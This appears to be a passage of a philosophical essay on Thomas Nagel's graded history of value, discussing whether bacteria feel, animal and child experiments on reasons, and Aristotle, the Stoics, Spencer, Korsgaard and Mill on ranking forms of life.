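Experiments on particular species can supply further evidence. Some test whether an animal will put up with something harmful to get something it wants. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees a choice of feeders marked with different colours. Some held a 40 per cent sugar solution but were heated to 55 degrees Celsius, hot enough to be harmful. The others were unheated and held solutions of between 10 and 40 per cent. When the unheated feeders were just as sweet, the bees avoided the hot ones, but the weaker the unheated solution was,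 the more they fed from the hot ones. They relied on the colours they had learned, so the trade-off took place in the brain and was not just a reflex where the body touched the heat.

This shows that bees weigh heat against sugar, but not that the heat hurts them. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a review of how scientists infer feelings from behaviour and nervous systems, similarly argues that the idea of pleasure as a common currency could explain an animal's choices without establishing that each choice involves conscious pleasure. The review allows that behavioural and neural evidence together can strengthen the case for conscious experience, but how much depends on what one thinks consciousness is.

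### Could a bacterium feel?

Some researchers would put the start of feeling much earlier. In *Valuing what happens* (2021), Lyon and Kuchling discuss valence, the positive or negative character that is one of the two components of basic emotion. They argue that every organism has to tell advantage from harm, and they propose a way to study valence in any organism, including those without nerves. But they say that nobody yet knows where in nature valence is found.

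Bacteria are more complicated than a summary of chemotaxis suggests. *The cognitive cell* notes that an *E. coli* cell has more than 10,000 receptors, and says that describing its behaviour as runs and tumbles is like describing human behaviour as walking and standing. *Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems* goes further and suggests that a bacterium might feel pleasure while it swims and pain while it tumbles.

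This proposal is hard to reconcile with how the cell behaves. Even when its surroundings aren't changing, *E. coli* spends roughly nine-tenths of its time running. On the simplest version of the proposal, it would enjoy all that time, even if it were starving. Adler's mutants would enjoy swimming towards a sugar they can't use. Both are possible, and people do enjoy artificial sweeteners. But biologists can already use the cell's receptors and chemical signals to explain when it tumbles, and pleasure adds nothing to the explanation.

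Arthur Reber and František Baluška argue that early life needed conscious experience to survive. They point out that even the simplest cells learn, remember and communicate. Without feeling, they say, organisms would have had only fixed reflexes and could not have survived in the changing surroundings of the early Earth. They conclude that life and sentience must have begun together.

Evan Thompson (not Michael Thompson, who wrote about life-forms) is sympathetic to this conclusion in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), though he finds a gap in the argument. Reber and Baluška need to show that flexible behaviour requires feeling, but they mostly assume it. They also point out that some single-celled organisms stop responding to their surroundings when given anaesthetics that make us unconscious. Critics reply that anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, so the loss of response needn't be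 a loss of feeling.

Evan Thompson, himself an enactivist, finds the same gap in enactivism. To conclude that all living things feel, enactivists would have to add that whatever regulates itself in response to good and bad conditions also feels attracted or repelled. But responding to what is good for you doesn't by definition include feeling it, and we can apparently explain the response without the feeling. He also points out that immune systems and insect colonies may regulate themselves in this way, though we don't think of them as individuals that feel.

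Scientists who trace emotion back to bacteria don't always mean that bacteria feel. The psychologist Eliza Bliss-Moreau, citing the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, suggested that bacteria may have rudimentary affect because they move towards food and away from acid. A commentary, *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, replies that LeDoux supports only part of this. He traced what he called survival circuits to the earliest organisms, but warned against attributing conscious feelings to other species on that basis. Fungi will grow back towards a place where they found food, even after someone has moved them. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (Šekrst, 2026) counts this as a minimal form of memory and cognition, which requires no neurons, but also keeps cognition separate from any claim about experience.

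The arguments that bacteria have feelings are inconclusive, but Evan Thompson thinks the arguments for restricting feeling to animals are inconclusive too. Some theorists point to the electrical activity of nerve cells, but bacteria and plant cells are also electrically active. Others observe that people adjust their posture without being aware of it, and infer that a bacterium could steer unconsciously. Thompson replies that people are otherwise conscious, so we can learn little from their unconscious adjustments about an organism that may never be conscious. He adds that it would be reasonable simply to assume that all life is sentient if the assumption led to new discoveries.

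Rabbits have a nervous system much like ours, and we would find their behaviour hard to understand if they felt nothing. Chemistry seems to explain the behaviour of bacteria. Nobody has shown that bacteria don't feel, but there is little reason at present to think they do.

### If the first two stages merge

If Reber and Baluška are nevertheless right, Nagel's history would have three stages instead of four, because the first organisms already had lives that felt good or bad. Sentientists would have to accept that every organism has a good, and Singer would have to accept that drowning feels like something to a tree. Korsgaard's coextension would match Nagel's, since every organism would be an animal in her sense.

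But this would support Nagel's conclusion without supporting his reason for it. He says the bacterium has a good because of its proper functioning, whereas it would now have one because of its feelings, as the rabbit does. The link between value and life would also hold only if every living thing could feel. Some bacteria form spores that stay dormant for years with almost no chemical activity. If a spore is alive but can't feel, sentientists could still deny that anything is good or bad for it.

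It would also be hard to say how many creatures each of us contains. Reber and Baluška propose that the cells of an animal's body keep their own sentience while contributing to the animal's. Before birth, cells between a baby's fingers die so that the fingers can separate. This is good for the baby but may be bad for the cells, if they can feel.

The two stages could also merge the other way, if nothing had a good until something could feel. The sufficiency claim would then be false, because living things existed for billions of years before anything had a good. The necessity claim would still hold as long as only living things can feel, and the rest of Nagel's sequence could stay the same. But his bacterium would no longer belong in the history of value. And if trees feel nothing, Nagel could no longer appeal to an old tree's own good to explain why cutting it down for fun is wrong.

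## Creatures that recognise reasons

A rabbit with a thorn in its paw tries to get rid of the pain without having to think that the pain is bad. The next creatures in Nagel's history do think that their pain is bad, which changes how we explain their actions.

Nagel's example in *Mind and Cosmos* is giving someone an aspirin. Suppose a woman gives one to a friend because she knows it will cure his headache. Nagel agrees that she wants the headache to go away, but says she wants this because she recognises that headaches are bad. So her judgement explains her desire. He thinks this kind of explanation is basic, meaning that we can't replace it with one about brain chemistry or psychological forces. He also thinks it involves some form of free will, though he admits that what this means is obscure.

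Nagel says people have "judgment-sensitive attitudes", a phrase he takes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon defined these in 1998 as attitudes that an ideally rational person would have when she judged there was sufficient reason for them, and would lose when she judged there wasn't. Fear is an example, because if you learn that a snake is harmless and agree that you have no reason to fear it, staying afraid is irrational. A dieter who sees no reason to eat can still be hungry without being irrational, so hunger is not a judgment-sensitive attitude.

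### A dog, a dentist and a stranger

A dog jerks its paw away from a hot pipe, a woman has a tooth filled so that it won't ache next month, and a man gives a stranger an aspirin. The pain the dog feels is enough to make it act, but the woman's tooth doesn't hurt yet, and the man will never feel the stranger's headache. Nagel thinks the woman and the man act because they recognise that these pains are bad. The woman can even put up with some pain at the dentist's, because she weighs it against the pain the filling will prevent.

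A follower of Hume would explain both cases by calmer desires. The woman has a steady concern for her own future, and the man has some benevolence towards strangers. This explains their behaviour just as well, but it fits less well with how we judge people who lack such concern. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Monday. Most of us think he is making a mistake, not just that he has unusual preferences. A Humean can say that the man would change his mind if he reflected calmly, but has to allow that he might not.

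Nagel's first book, *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), argues for concern about others by comparing it to concern for one's own future. As Setiya describes the argument, someone who ignores her future fails to see that she is equally real at every stage of her life, and someone who ignores other people's interests fails to see herself "as merely one person among others". The comparison has an obvious gap, because next month's toothache will be her own and a stranger's headache won't. But it shows that a pain can give someone a reason to act even when she isn't feeling it, which removes one objection to altruism.

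Desires also don't always make sense of what people do. Lott discusses Talbot Brewer's claim that a desire explains an action only if it shows what the agent saw as worth choosing. Warren Quinn, another American philosopher, had imagined a man with an urge to switch on every radio he sees, without wanting to hear music or news. The urge lets us predict what he will do, but it gives him no reason to do it. A dog is easier to understand, since it finds food and warmth attractive. So finding something attractive can't be what distinguishes the later creatures in Nagel's history.

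### Reflective distance

Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that people can turn their attention to their own perceptions and desires. Other animals are conscious of the world and act on what they want, but in her view they aren't aware of their desires as desires. When a person notices an impulse, she gains some distance from it and can ask whether it gives her a reason to act. She can't answer that question just by pointing out that she has the impulse.

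A dog may hesitate between a piece of meat and an angry owner. On Korsgaard's account, it has two conflicting impulses and acts on the stronger one, without asking whether the meat is worth a scolding. People often act without reflecting too, but what matters is that they are able to reflect. A driver who brakes for a dog has no time to reflect, but she could explain afterwards why she braked, and she might have driven on if she had known that the dog was a cardboard cut-out.

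Nagel and Korsgaard agree about this ability but disagree about what it achieves. Nagel thinks reflection can discover reasons that were already there. Korsgaard holds that calling something a reason means saying that an impulse has passed the test of reflection. The test depends on one's "practical identity", a description under which one values oneself, such as being a parent or simply a human being. In a reply printed in the same book, Nagel considered someone who accepts death rather than betray others to their killers. He objected that this person's reason comes from the danger to the others, not from a self-conception, which itself follows from caring about them. That seems right about the person's own thinking, although Korsgaard could accept it and still ask why the danger should count as a reason for someone who doesn't care.

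The philosopher John McDowell shows how much this ability changes by imagining a wolf that acquires reason ("Two Sorts of Naturalism", 1995). Before, the wolf simply joined in its pack's hunts. Now it can think of alternatives, such as idling while the others hunt and then taking a share of the kill, and it can ask why it should do its part.

If we tell the wolf that wolves hunt cooperatively, we are making one of Michael Thompson's natural-historical judgements, which, like the one about mayflies, needn't be true of every individual. If we add that wolves need to cooperate, the wolf can agree that the pack needs hunters but notice that the pack can manage with one fewer. An idle wolf is defective by the standards of its kind, but this wolf can ask why it should care about being defective.

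McDowell thinks reason also allows the wolf to question its appetite for free meat, so he doesn't conclude that it should be selfish. He thinks upbringing gives people a "second nature", which lets them see another person's need, for example, as a reason to help. They can criticise parts of this outlook only by relying on other parts, and no description of human biology can replace that criticism. Nagel agrees that reasoning about value must rely on other judgements about value, but McDowell's account makes it harder to say what a well-brought-up person could tell someone whose upbringing went badly.

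### Apes and small children

Korsgaard's distinction between people and other animals is partly a claim about what animals can do, so experiments bear on it. In 1996 Sarah Boysen and colleagues tested five chimpanzees that had learned to use numerals. Each chimpanzee chose between two amounts of sweets, but the experimenter took away the amount it chose and gave it the other, so it had to point to the smaller amount to get the larger one. None of them managed this when they could see the sweets. When the experimenters used numerals instead, all five immediately began to do better.

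Stephanie Carlson and colleagues published a similar experiment with children in 2005. A child had to point to two treats to get five. Four-year-olds did this better than three-year-olds, but the three-year-olds improved when a picture of a mouse stood for the small amount and an elephant for the large one.

Symbols helped the chimpanzees and children resist a strong impulse, which looks like a simple form of reflective distance. But the symbols may only have weakened the impulse. A chimpanzee can point to the lower numeral without asking itself whether wanting sweets is a reason to point at them.

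Apes can also prepare for later needs. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call let five bonobos and five orangutans take a tool away and bring it back an hour later, when they could use it to get food. The apes did so more often than expected by chance, and some succeeded after a delay of fourteen hours. This resembles the woman's trip to the dentist. Sceptics reply that the apes may have learned to like the tool because it had led to food before, in which case they weren't thinking about the future.

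The best evidence that apes respond to reasons concerns belief. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees conflicting clues about where food was. The chimpanzees changed their minds when the new clue was stronger than the old one, but not when it was weaker. They also took account of evidence that an earlier clue was unreliable. It is hard to describe this without saying they weighed evidence. Nagel could accept that, because he distinguishes a general ability to reason from the ability to recognise reasons for *action*, which develops out of an animal's motives and will. A chimpanzee might be good at judging where food is without ever considering whether it has a reason to eat it.

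Children start helping strangers before they can discuss reasons. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2006 that 22 of 24 children aged eighteen months helped an unfamiliar adult at least once, for example by handing back a marker he had dropped. They got no reward or praise, and they seldom returned the marker if he had thrown it down on purpose. Three young chimpanzees also fetched things that a person couldn't reach. The children understood what the adult was trying to do, but it is less clear whether they saw his difficulty as a reason to help or just felt like helping.

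Resisting an impulse, planning, weighing evidence and helping seem to be separate abilities, although Nagel describes the arrival of self-conscious creatures in a single sentence. Some animals have several of these abilities to some degree. None of these experiments shows an animal asking whether it *should* do what it wants, and it is hard to imagine how an experiment could show this in an animal without language.

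### Which comes first, value or reasons?

Nagel writes that reasons apply "only to beings with reason", whereas value applies much more widely. A woman has a reason to give her friend an aspirin because headaches are bad, so the value explains the reason. Many philosophers, including Scanlon, reverse this order. On their "reasons-first" view, for something to be good is just for it to have features that give us reason to favour it. This makes it easy to see why goodness should guide what we do.

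Keller (2022), in *Goodness beyond Reason*, argues that the reasons-first view has trouble with the truth that water is good for plants. Reasons-first theorists can either explain this truth in terms of reasons or say that it doesn't need such an explanation.

Philosophers who explain what is good for a plant by reasons have to say whose reasons these are. The plant has none, because it can't favour anything. There is a reason why plants take up water, but only in the sense that there is a reason why volcanoes erupt. Scanlon suggests that the reasons are ours. On his view, water is good for a plant because, if we shared the plant's interest in its own survival, we would have reason to make sure it got some. Keller replies that this reverses the explanation. A gardener who cares about a fern has reason to water it because water is good for it, and water would be good for it even if there were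 no gardeners.

The other option is to deny that the fact about plants needs reasons behind it. Reasons-first theorists already say something like this about spelling. There is a correct way to spell "kerfuffle", but the rule has no authority of its own, because people made it up. Keller points out that nobody made up what plants need. The philosopher John Skorupski has a better reply. He argues that something is normative, or action-guiding, only if reasoning agents can use it to guide what they do. "Water is good for plants" would then just describe what keeps plants alive. Keller objects that water seems to be good for plants in the same way that it is good for us, so it would be odd to treat only the fact about us as normative.

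Skorupski's reply still seems the best available, because many people have independent grounds for treating the two facts differently. Feinberg and Singer, for example, thought plants don't benefit from water in the sense that people do, and they weren't trying to defend a theory of reasons. Keller's objection will persuade only those who already think a plant's good is like ours.

But the reply works only for organisms that feel nothing. Keller mentions an example from Krister Bykvist and Kent Hurtig, a world that contains egrets with feelings but no rational creatures. The egrets' pain seems bad in that world, and this judgement is much harder to dismiss as a plain description. Philip Stratton-Lake answers that a fact can be a reason to do something even in a world where nobody can do it. On this view, there is a reason to relieve the egrets' pain, although nobody can act on it.

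Nagel can't use this answer, given his more recent view. According to Ladwig's *Die wandelbare Wahrheit der Moral* (2025), a review of Nagel's 2023 book, Nagel thinks that severe pain was already bad in the age of the dinosaurs, but that there was no reason to do anything about it because no creature could have understood such a reason. If pain's badness consisted in reasons, pain wouldn't have been bad then. So Nagel has to treat value as prior to reasons, at least in the case of pain.

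### Reasons that don't depend on one's own good

The last step in Nagel's history starts from one's own pain. In an earlier chapter of *Mind and Cosmos*, he says that people can generalise from the obvious badness of their own suffering, and so see that causing another creature to suffer counts against an action. But an egoist could consistently generalise in a different way, and conclude that each person has a reason to avoid only their own pain. To reach Nagel's conclusion, you have to think that your pain is bad because of what it is like, not because it is yours. Nagel finds this so obvious that in the Tanner lectures he called it crazy to ask how a groaning stranger's pain could give you a reason.

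Some reasons of this kind have little to do with preventing suffering. Nagel's *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* (2023) opens with a story about the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who was a British intelligence officer in the Second World War. Hampshire had to question a collaborator captured by the French Resistance. The prisoner would talk only if Hampshire promised to hand him over to the British. Hampshire knew that the French were going to shoot the man and wouldn't make a false promise, so he learned nothing. A lie might have saved many lives. Nagel thinks Hampshire's refusal was more than squeamishness, because the way we treat the person in front of us can matter apart from the results. Hampshire's reason didn't depend on his own good or on the sum of everyone else's.

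### Reasons that nobody could yet see

In the 2023 book, Nagel also asks whether people discover such reasons the way chemists discovered what salt is made of. Salt was sodium chloride long before anyone knew it. Nagel thinks some moral truths are different, because they are about what people have reason to do, and a reason has to be accessible to the people it applies to. They needn't have recognised it, but they must have had some way to do so at the time. He calls this "person-dependent realism", according to O'Grady's review for *Philosophy Now*, *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, & Moral Progress*.

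Nagel's main example is free expression. Thomas More, the sixteenth-century English statesman, persecuted heretics. Nagel thinks More couldn't have grasped the case for letting them speak, since it depends on ideas about what a state owes its citizens that nobody had yet worked out. So, in Nagel's view, the reasons for free expression didn't apply to More. By contrast, Nagel thinks people in the past could have seen that there was nothing wrong with homosexuality, though most didn't.

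Reviewers differ about whether Nagel thinks slavery was always wrong. O'Grady reports his suggestion that its timeless wrongness may be "just a projection into the past". Cottingham, in *Thomas Nagel, Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, quotes him as saying that it was wrong "all along", because the ancient Greeks could have sensed that there was something sickening about it. Setiya also reads him as saying that the Greeks should have recognised the injustice between master and slave. O'Grady himself mentions Nagel's suggestion that Aristotle defended slavery because he dimly saw that it was wrong. Nagel is therefore probably raising the projection as a possibility, not endorsing it.

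Ladwig objects that Nagel confuses acting wrongly with deserving blame. Nobody has ever been able to prove that any religion is true, and this has always counted against forcing people to accept one. It was a reason for More too, whether or not he could see it. If he couldn't, we shouldn't blame him, but what he did was still wrong. Nagel rejects this alternative in a footnote because he thinks an act can be wrong only if the agent had a reason not to do it.

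Before anyone knew about germs, doctors carried infections from one patient to the next. It is natural to say that they had a reason to wash their hands, even though they couldn't have known it. Nagel could reply that these doctors lacked only a fact, since they already understood that saving a patient is a reason to do something. More lacked the idea that would have made the fact matter. The difference is real, but it isn't obvious why a missing idea should remove a reason when a missing fact doesn't. Ladwig's view is simpler and preserves most of what Nagel wants, including his reluctance to condemn More.

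Nagel thinks that the dinosaurs' pain gave them no reasons because they couldn't have understood any. He consistently applies the same test to people who lack a particular idea, and to us. Cottingham reports Nagel's warning that later generations may find us too pig-headed or dishonest to admit some moral truths that we could already recognise. On his view, those truths apply to us now, but any that depend on ideas we can't yet form do not.

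## How the later stages relate to the earlier ones

The creatures at the end of Nagel's history recognise reasons, but they still digest food and feel pain. Calling the history "graded" could mean any of four things about how its stages are related.

| Sense of "graded" | What it claims | A case where this holds but the next sense doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | The stages come one after another | A tadpole breathes with gills and a frog with lungs, but the frog hasn't kept the gills |
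| Layered | Each stage keeps what came before and adds something | Someone learns to whistle, and digests lunch exactly as before |
| Transformed | The new capacity changes how the older ones work | Adolescence changes how a child eats, sleeps and plays, but a teenager's life isn't better than a child's |
| Ranked | Later stages are better or higher | |

Each step from one row to the next needs a further argument. Nagel's passage commits him to the first sense. It also commits him to something like the second, because his reflective creatures still get headaches. Older philosophers who arranged living things in a series often held three or four of these views at once.

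### Aristotle's triangle and square

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes living things from lifeless ones by their having a soul, so even plants have one. He observes that "living" can mean thinking, perceiving, moving about, or feeding and growing, and that we call a thing alive if it does any of these. Plants only feed and grow. All animals also have at least the sense of touch. Aristotle argues that whatever can sense can feel pleasure and pain, and that whatever feels these has desires. Few living things can also think.

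In Aristotle's series, the later powers depend on the earlier ones. Every mortal creature that perceives must also feed, though plants feed without perceiving. The series isn't an order in time, because Aristotle thought that species had always existed. Still, dependence would help to explain Nagel's order. If perceiving requires a body that feeds itself, creatures that perceive couldn't have appeared before creatures that feed. Mind, at the top of the series, may be an exception, since Aristotle suspected that it alone could exist apart from the other powers.

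Aristotle compares the kinds of soul to geometrical figures. The power to perceive potentially contains the power to feed, just as a square potentially contains a triangle. Drawing a diagonal across a square makes two triangles, but there is no triangle there until you draw it. Nor do you normally make a square by drawing a triangle and adding to it. On this comparison, a dog has one soul that does what a plant's does and more, rather than a plant's soul with a second soul on top.

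Aristotle's comparison of souls to figures may also help us think about having a good. He says that a general definition of "figure" fits every figure without specifying what is peculiar to any of them, and that the same is true of "soul", so we have to ask separately what the soul of a plant, an animal or a human being is. If "good" works the same way, a bacterium's good and a rabbit's may have very little in common, perhaps only that things can go well or badly for each. Since squares aren't better than triangles, the comparison doesn't support a ranking.

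Aristotle assigns reproduction and feeding to the same basic power, which bears on the problem that reproduction posed for the organisational account. Coates and Lennox (2020) argue in *Aristotle on the Unity of the Nutritive and Reproductive Functions* that, for Aristotle, both activities aim at preserving the form, life and being of the individual organism. On that view, division would be part of a bacterium's own good, even though the original cell may not survive it.

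### The Stoics and the thinking vine

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, also had a three-part series, made up of plants, animals and rational beings. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (edited by R. D. Hicks in 1925), reports that on their view nature runs the lives of plants, and some processes in our own bodies, without impulse or sensation. Animals also have impulse, which leads them to seek food. Their first impulse is to preserve themselves, and pleasure is only a by-product, like the bloom on a thriving plant. Animals live naturally by following impulse, while rational beings do so by following reason, which "supervenes to shape impulse scientifically".

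"Scientifically" translates a Greek noun meaning a craftsman. So the Stoics thought reason worked on hunger as a carpenter works on wood, rather than being one more impulse alongside it, which makes their series a clear example of transformation. According to Diogenes Laertius, one of their definitions of good is the natural perfection of a rational being as rational. By that definition, plants and animals have no good, even though they have natural ways of living.

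Cicero considers a rival view in *De Finibus*, a set of dialogues about the highest good that he wrote in 45 BC. The view's spokesman, Piso, follows the philosopher Antiochus, who claimed to be reviving Plato's Academy. Piso asks us to imagine a vine. It can do little to keep itself in good condition, so a vine-dresser prunes it and props it up. If it gained senses, desires and the ability to move, it would do this work for itself, and it would look after its new senses too. Its good would resemble the old one, but would be an animal's good rather than a plant's. If it then gained a human mind, it would still protect everything it had before, but it would value the mind most.

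The Stoics take a different view of what happens to the earlier goods. Cato, their spokesman in Cicero, says that moral action develops later, out of the things that first attract us, and then attracts us far more strongly than they did. The Stoics concluded that virtue is the only real good, and that health is merely something we have reason to prefer.

Cicero, answering Cato in his own voice, says that people keep their senses when they acquire reason, unlike corn, which discards its blade once the ear has formed. He argues that if the art of vine-growing lived inside the vine, it would rank itself above the leaves but still want the whole plant to be healthy. He can't see how the Stoics start from a creature's concern for its whole self and end up valuing only one part.

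In *The Appeal to Nature in Cicero's De finibus*, Kelsey Ward (2024) sets out two views of a virtuous person who is tortured unjustly. The Stoics insist that she is happy, while followers of Antiochus say she is happy but would be happier without the torture. The second view sounds more sensible, but Cicero objects that if nothing is better than virtue, it is odd for bodily comfort to make the difference between a happy life and the happiest one.

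Kelsey Ward also thinks Cicero treats the Stoics unfairly. Cicero complains that they never connect an infant's concern for itself with an adult's concern for virtue, but they had a theory of this development, called *oikeiosis*. According to the theory, as children grow up and become able to reason, their concern extends from themselves to their community and finally to all humanity.

According to Diogenes Laertius, one Stoic defined the goal of life as acting with good reason in selecting what is natural. By that definition, a Stoic vine with a mind would still choose water and good soil, just as Piso's would. The philosophers would disagree only about a vine that chose well and withered anyway. Piso would say it had lost something good, which the Stoics would deny.

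Piso's answer is easier to believe, especially if the vine can feel itself withering. Nagel has to agree, because he thinks a headache is still bad for someone who can reason about it. But Cicero's argument doesn't prove it. We could keep all our earlier capacities and still find that what they get for us no longer counts as good. The example doesn't support Piso's ranking either, because his vine loves its mind most only on his prior assumption that reason is the most excellent part of anything that has it.

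*Telos*, the Greek word for an end, may have made this assumption harder to notice. *The Loeb Editor's Introduction* to Cicero's book explains that once philosophers ranked goods on a scale, with the life of the intellect at the top, the word came to mean the highest good more than the aim of an activity. But something such as a dandelion can have an aim without being on a scale.

### Spencer's scale of conduct

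The philosopher Herbert Spencer treated the series as a history. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and traced its evolution from microscopic creatures to human societies. He placed at the bottom a single-celled animal that swims about at random and finds food or gets eaten by chance. More evolved animals adjust their actions to their surroundings in more ways, so they survive longer and raise more of their young.

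Spencer proposed measuring the life that conduct sustains by multiplying its length by its breadth, meaning the amount of activity in a given time. An oyster, safe in its shell, may outlive a cuttlefish, but he thought the cuttlefish is far more active in any given period. He thought conduct is best when it simultaneously gives the fullest life to oneself, one's offspring and other people.

Some of this is out of date, since we now know that even *E. coli*, a simpler organism than the one Spencer started with, steers. His measure also has no unit. If an oyster lives ten years and a cuttlefish two, the cuttlefish scores higher only if it does more than five times as much living each year, and Spencer gives us no way to check this. Evolution also doesn't always move up his scale. Tapeworms descend from animals with guts, but lost their own after their ancestors began living inside other animals'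 guts.

Spencer admitted that prolonging life is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain. But then pleasure makes one life better than another, and a long, busy, miserable life wouldn't rank high. In 1903 G. E. Moore complained that Spencer's readers could easily take "more evolved" to mean "better", when the one doesn't imply the other. Moore seems right, because Spencer gives the stages an order in time, while the ranking comes from a separate belief about pleasure.

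### Frosting or baked-in chocolate

Korsgaard takes over Aristotle's three kinds of living thing but argues that each new capacity transforms the old activities as well as adding new ones. Animals get food and produce offspring, as plants do, but they do so by perceiving and acting. These powers also let animals do things that plants never do, such as playing and loving. Reason changes human life in the same way. Instinct broadly sets how other animals live, so members of a species live much the same life, whereas a person can choose a way of life. People also take up new pursuits, such as seeking knowledge for its own sake.

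In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012), the philosopher Matthew Boyle named the opposing view "additive". He says an additive theory first describes human perception and desire without mentioning reason, then adds reason as a separate capacity that monitors and regulates them. Boyle raises two difficulties. If perception and desire are by nature independent of reason, it is hard to explain how reason can interact with them in the right way. It is also hard to explain why I should call the animal whose hunger I supervise "I" and not "it".

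The second difficulty matters more for a theory of value. If the animal were an "it" separate from me, its toothache would be bad for the animal, and I would need a further reason to mind, which nobody with toothache needs.

Boyle counts Aristotle as an ally, though *Human Rationality* (2021) questions whether Boyle reads him correctly. The comparison of souls with figures supports Boyle's reading, but Aristotle's suggestion that mind might exist on its own seems closer to an additive theory.

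*Transformative Embodied Cognition* (Dave Ward, 2025) compares additive reason to frosting on a plain cupcake, and transformative reason to chocolate baked into it. Defenders of the additive view can appeal to skills such as catching a ball. A baseball fielder reaches a high ball by running so that it seems to cross her field of view at a steady rate, without calculating where it will land. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought we share such unreflective skills with animals and infants, and that reasoning is built on top of them. Ward replies that reason can be part of a skill even when the skill is unreflective. For instance, the fielder may stop running when a teammate calls for the ball, because she takes the call as a reason to leave it.

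The baked-in view has difficulty limiting which capacities count as rational. Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of 'Creeping Rationalism'*, discusses the proposal that a capacity is rational if we can ask "Why?" about some of its exercises. We can ask why someone walked over there or held her breath, so walking and breathing seem to count as rational capacities. The theory then implies that science can't completely explain them, which seems implausible. Hegarty argues that the promising ways of limiting the theory either are circular or conflict with its main commitments.

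Korsgaard's claim about feeding also needs a limit. Reason affects what a person eats, when and with whom, and whether she fasts, but she digests her food much as a dog does. The Stoics were probably right that some of what goes on in us is plantlike, in which case reason transforms only part of an animal's life.

An account can also make the transformation too deep. *Transformative Theories of Rationality* argues that if other animals don't perceive in exactly the sense we do, they don't perceive at all. A similar argument about pain would threaten Nagel's last step. If human pain were a different kind of thing from a rabbit's, knowing that ours is bad would give us little reason to think the rabbit's is bad too.

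Pain can change a good deal and still be pain. A woman in a dentist's chair knows why it hurts and that it will soon stop, which a rabbit at the vet's does not, but she may also have dreaded the appointment for a week. Reason makes her pain easier to bear in one way and harder in another. The pain still hurts both her and the rabbit, which is all that Nagel's argument requires.

### Is it better to be a human being?

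Each new capacity brings new ways for life to go badly as well as new goods. People, unlike pigs, can lie awake worrying about money. So even if the stages were only layers, and a person had every good that a pig has and others besides, that would show at most that a human life *can* contain more good than a pig's, not that the average human life is better.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by nearly everyone who knows both. Few people would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have, so he concluded that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig. He added that if the pig disagrees, it is because it knows only its own side of the question.

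But Mill's judges also know only one side if Korsgaard is right that reason changes how we eat. Socrates ate only as a human being, so he would never have had the pleasure that a pig gets from eating. Mill's test therefore works best if reason leaves the pig's pleasures unchanged, so that we can experience them too. It also isn't surprising that creatures who value thinking would refuse to give it up. Cicero's vine would value its mind only after it had one.

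Whether human lives are better than other animals' lives depends partly on what makes anything good, as Korsgaard shows. On G. E. Moore's theory, things like art and knowledge simply have the property of being valuable, and human lives are richer because we can take part in more of them. For a hedonist the question is open, because other animals take such evident delight in simple things that some of them might live better than we do. On Korsgaard's own theory there is no general answer.

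The biocentrist Paul Taylor denied that human beings are superior to other living things. People who think we are superior usually mention reason, art or morality. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Taylor pointed out that other species have their own excellences, such as the cheetah's speed and the eagle's eyesight, and argued that anyone who says ours count for more is judging by what matters in a human life. He also argued that we aren't morally better than lions, because lions can't be morally good or bad.

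This is a good reply to someone who ranks creatures by their abilities, but it works less well against Mill, who was comparing how much each life offers the creature living it. It also doesn't establish the equality that Taylor's wider argument for respecting nature relies on, because if every argument for human superiority fails, humans and lions might be equal, or ranking them might make no sense.

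Korsgaard takes the second view. She argues that everything good is good *for* someone, so we have to ask for whom a human life would be better. It wouldn't be better for the pig, which has no use for philosophy. In her view, philosophising is good for a person just as running is good for a horse, because it realises that creature's nature. We can compare the lives of two creatures only by the goods they share. A starving, frightened dog is worse off in those respects than a safe, well-fed person, but we can't count poetry as a further advantage of the person's life.

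Her view also lets us compare different states of the same creature. A dog that goes lame is worse off than it was, by the standards of its own life. A case from Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) complicates such comparisons. A brain injury leaves an intelligent man like a contented baby, with all his wants satisfied. Most of us think something terrible has happened to him, though he doesn't mind. If we're right, a simpler life can be worse for someone even when it feels fine to them.

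Korsgaard could say that the man has lost what was good for him as a rational being, and that a baby or a pig in a similar state has lost nothing. This answer compares each creature only with itself. But the man can no longer see his loss, so she would have to explain why his former standpoint, or the kind of creature he is, should count for more than his present standpoint.

Many people feel they need a ranking of lives for emergencies. Almost anyone who can save either a child or a mouse from a fire will save the child, and won't find the choice difficult. Korsgaard could say that each would lose everything that matters to it, but that doesn't tell us which to save. A belief that human lives contain more good would justify saving the child. A special obligation to other people might also justify it. This would be an agent-relative reason in Nagel's sense, and wouldn't require a common measure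 for the good of children and mice.

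## Different forms of life, different goods

In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel says that different forms of life generate different values, and that it would be a mistake to look for a common denominator, for which pleasure is the usual candidate. Without a measure that fits both, we couldn't say that a child's life contains more good than a mouse's. Nagel also thinks we can't fully appreciate what is good or bad in most of these forms of life, because they are "only dimly accessible" to us from the inside.

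Cows enjoy grass and lions enjoy meat, but a hedonist can say that pleasure is what is good in both lives and only its sources differ. So the variety alone doesn't prove Nagel's point. He has better evidence in human life, where he counts beauty, love and knowledge as goods alongside pleasure. People who would refuse the experience machine apparently agree that such goods aren't just means to pleasant feelings. If pleasure can't measure how good even one kind of life is, it is unlikely to do so for all of them. If a bacterium has a good, that good can't consist in pleasure unless bacteria feel.

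Pluralism also helps Nagel answer an argument for subjectivism. What seems obviously valuable to us depends heavily on our biology. We care about friendship, for example, partly because our ancestors lived in groups. Subjectivists can easily accept this, but Nagel argues that realists can too. Eucalyptus leaves nourish koalas and poison most other mammals, and neither fact depends on anyone's attitudes. In the same way, friendship could be objectively good for people and no good for an octopus.

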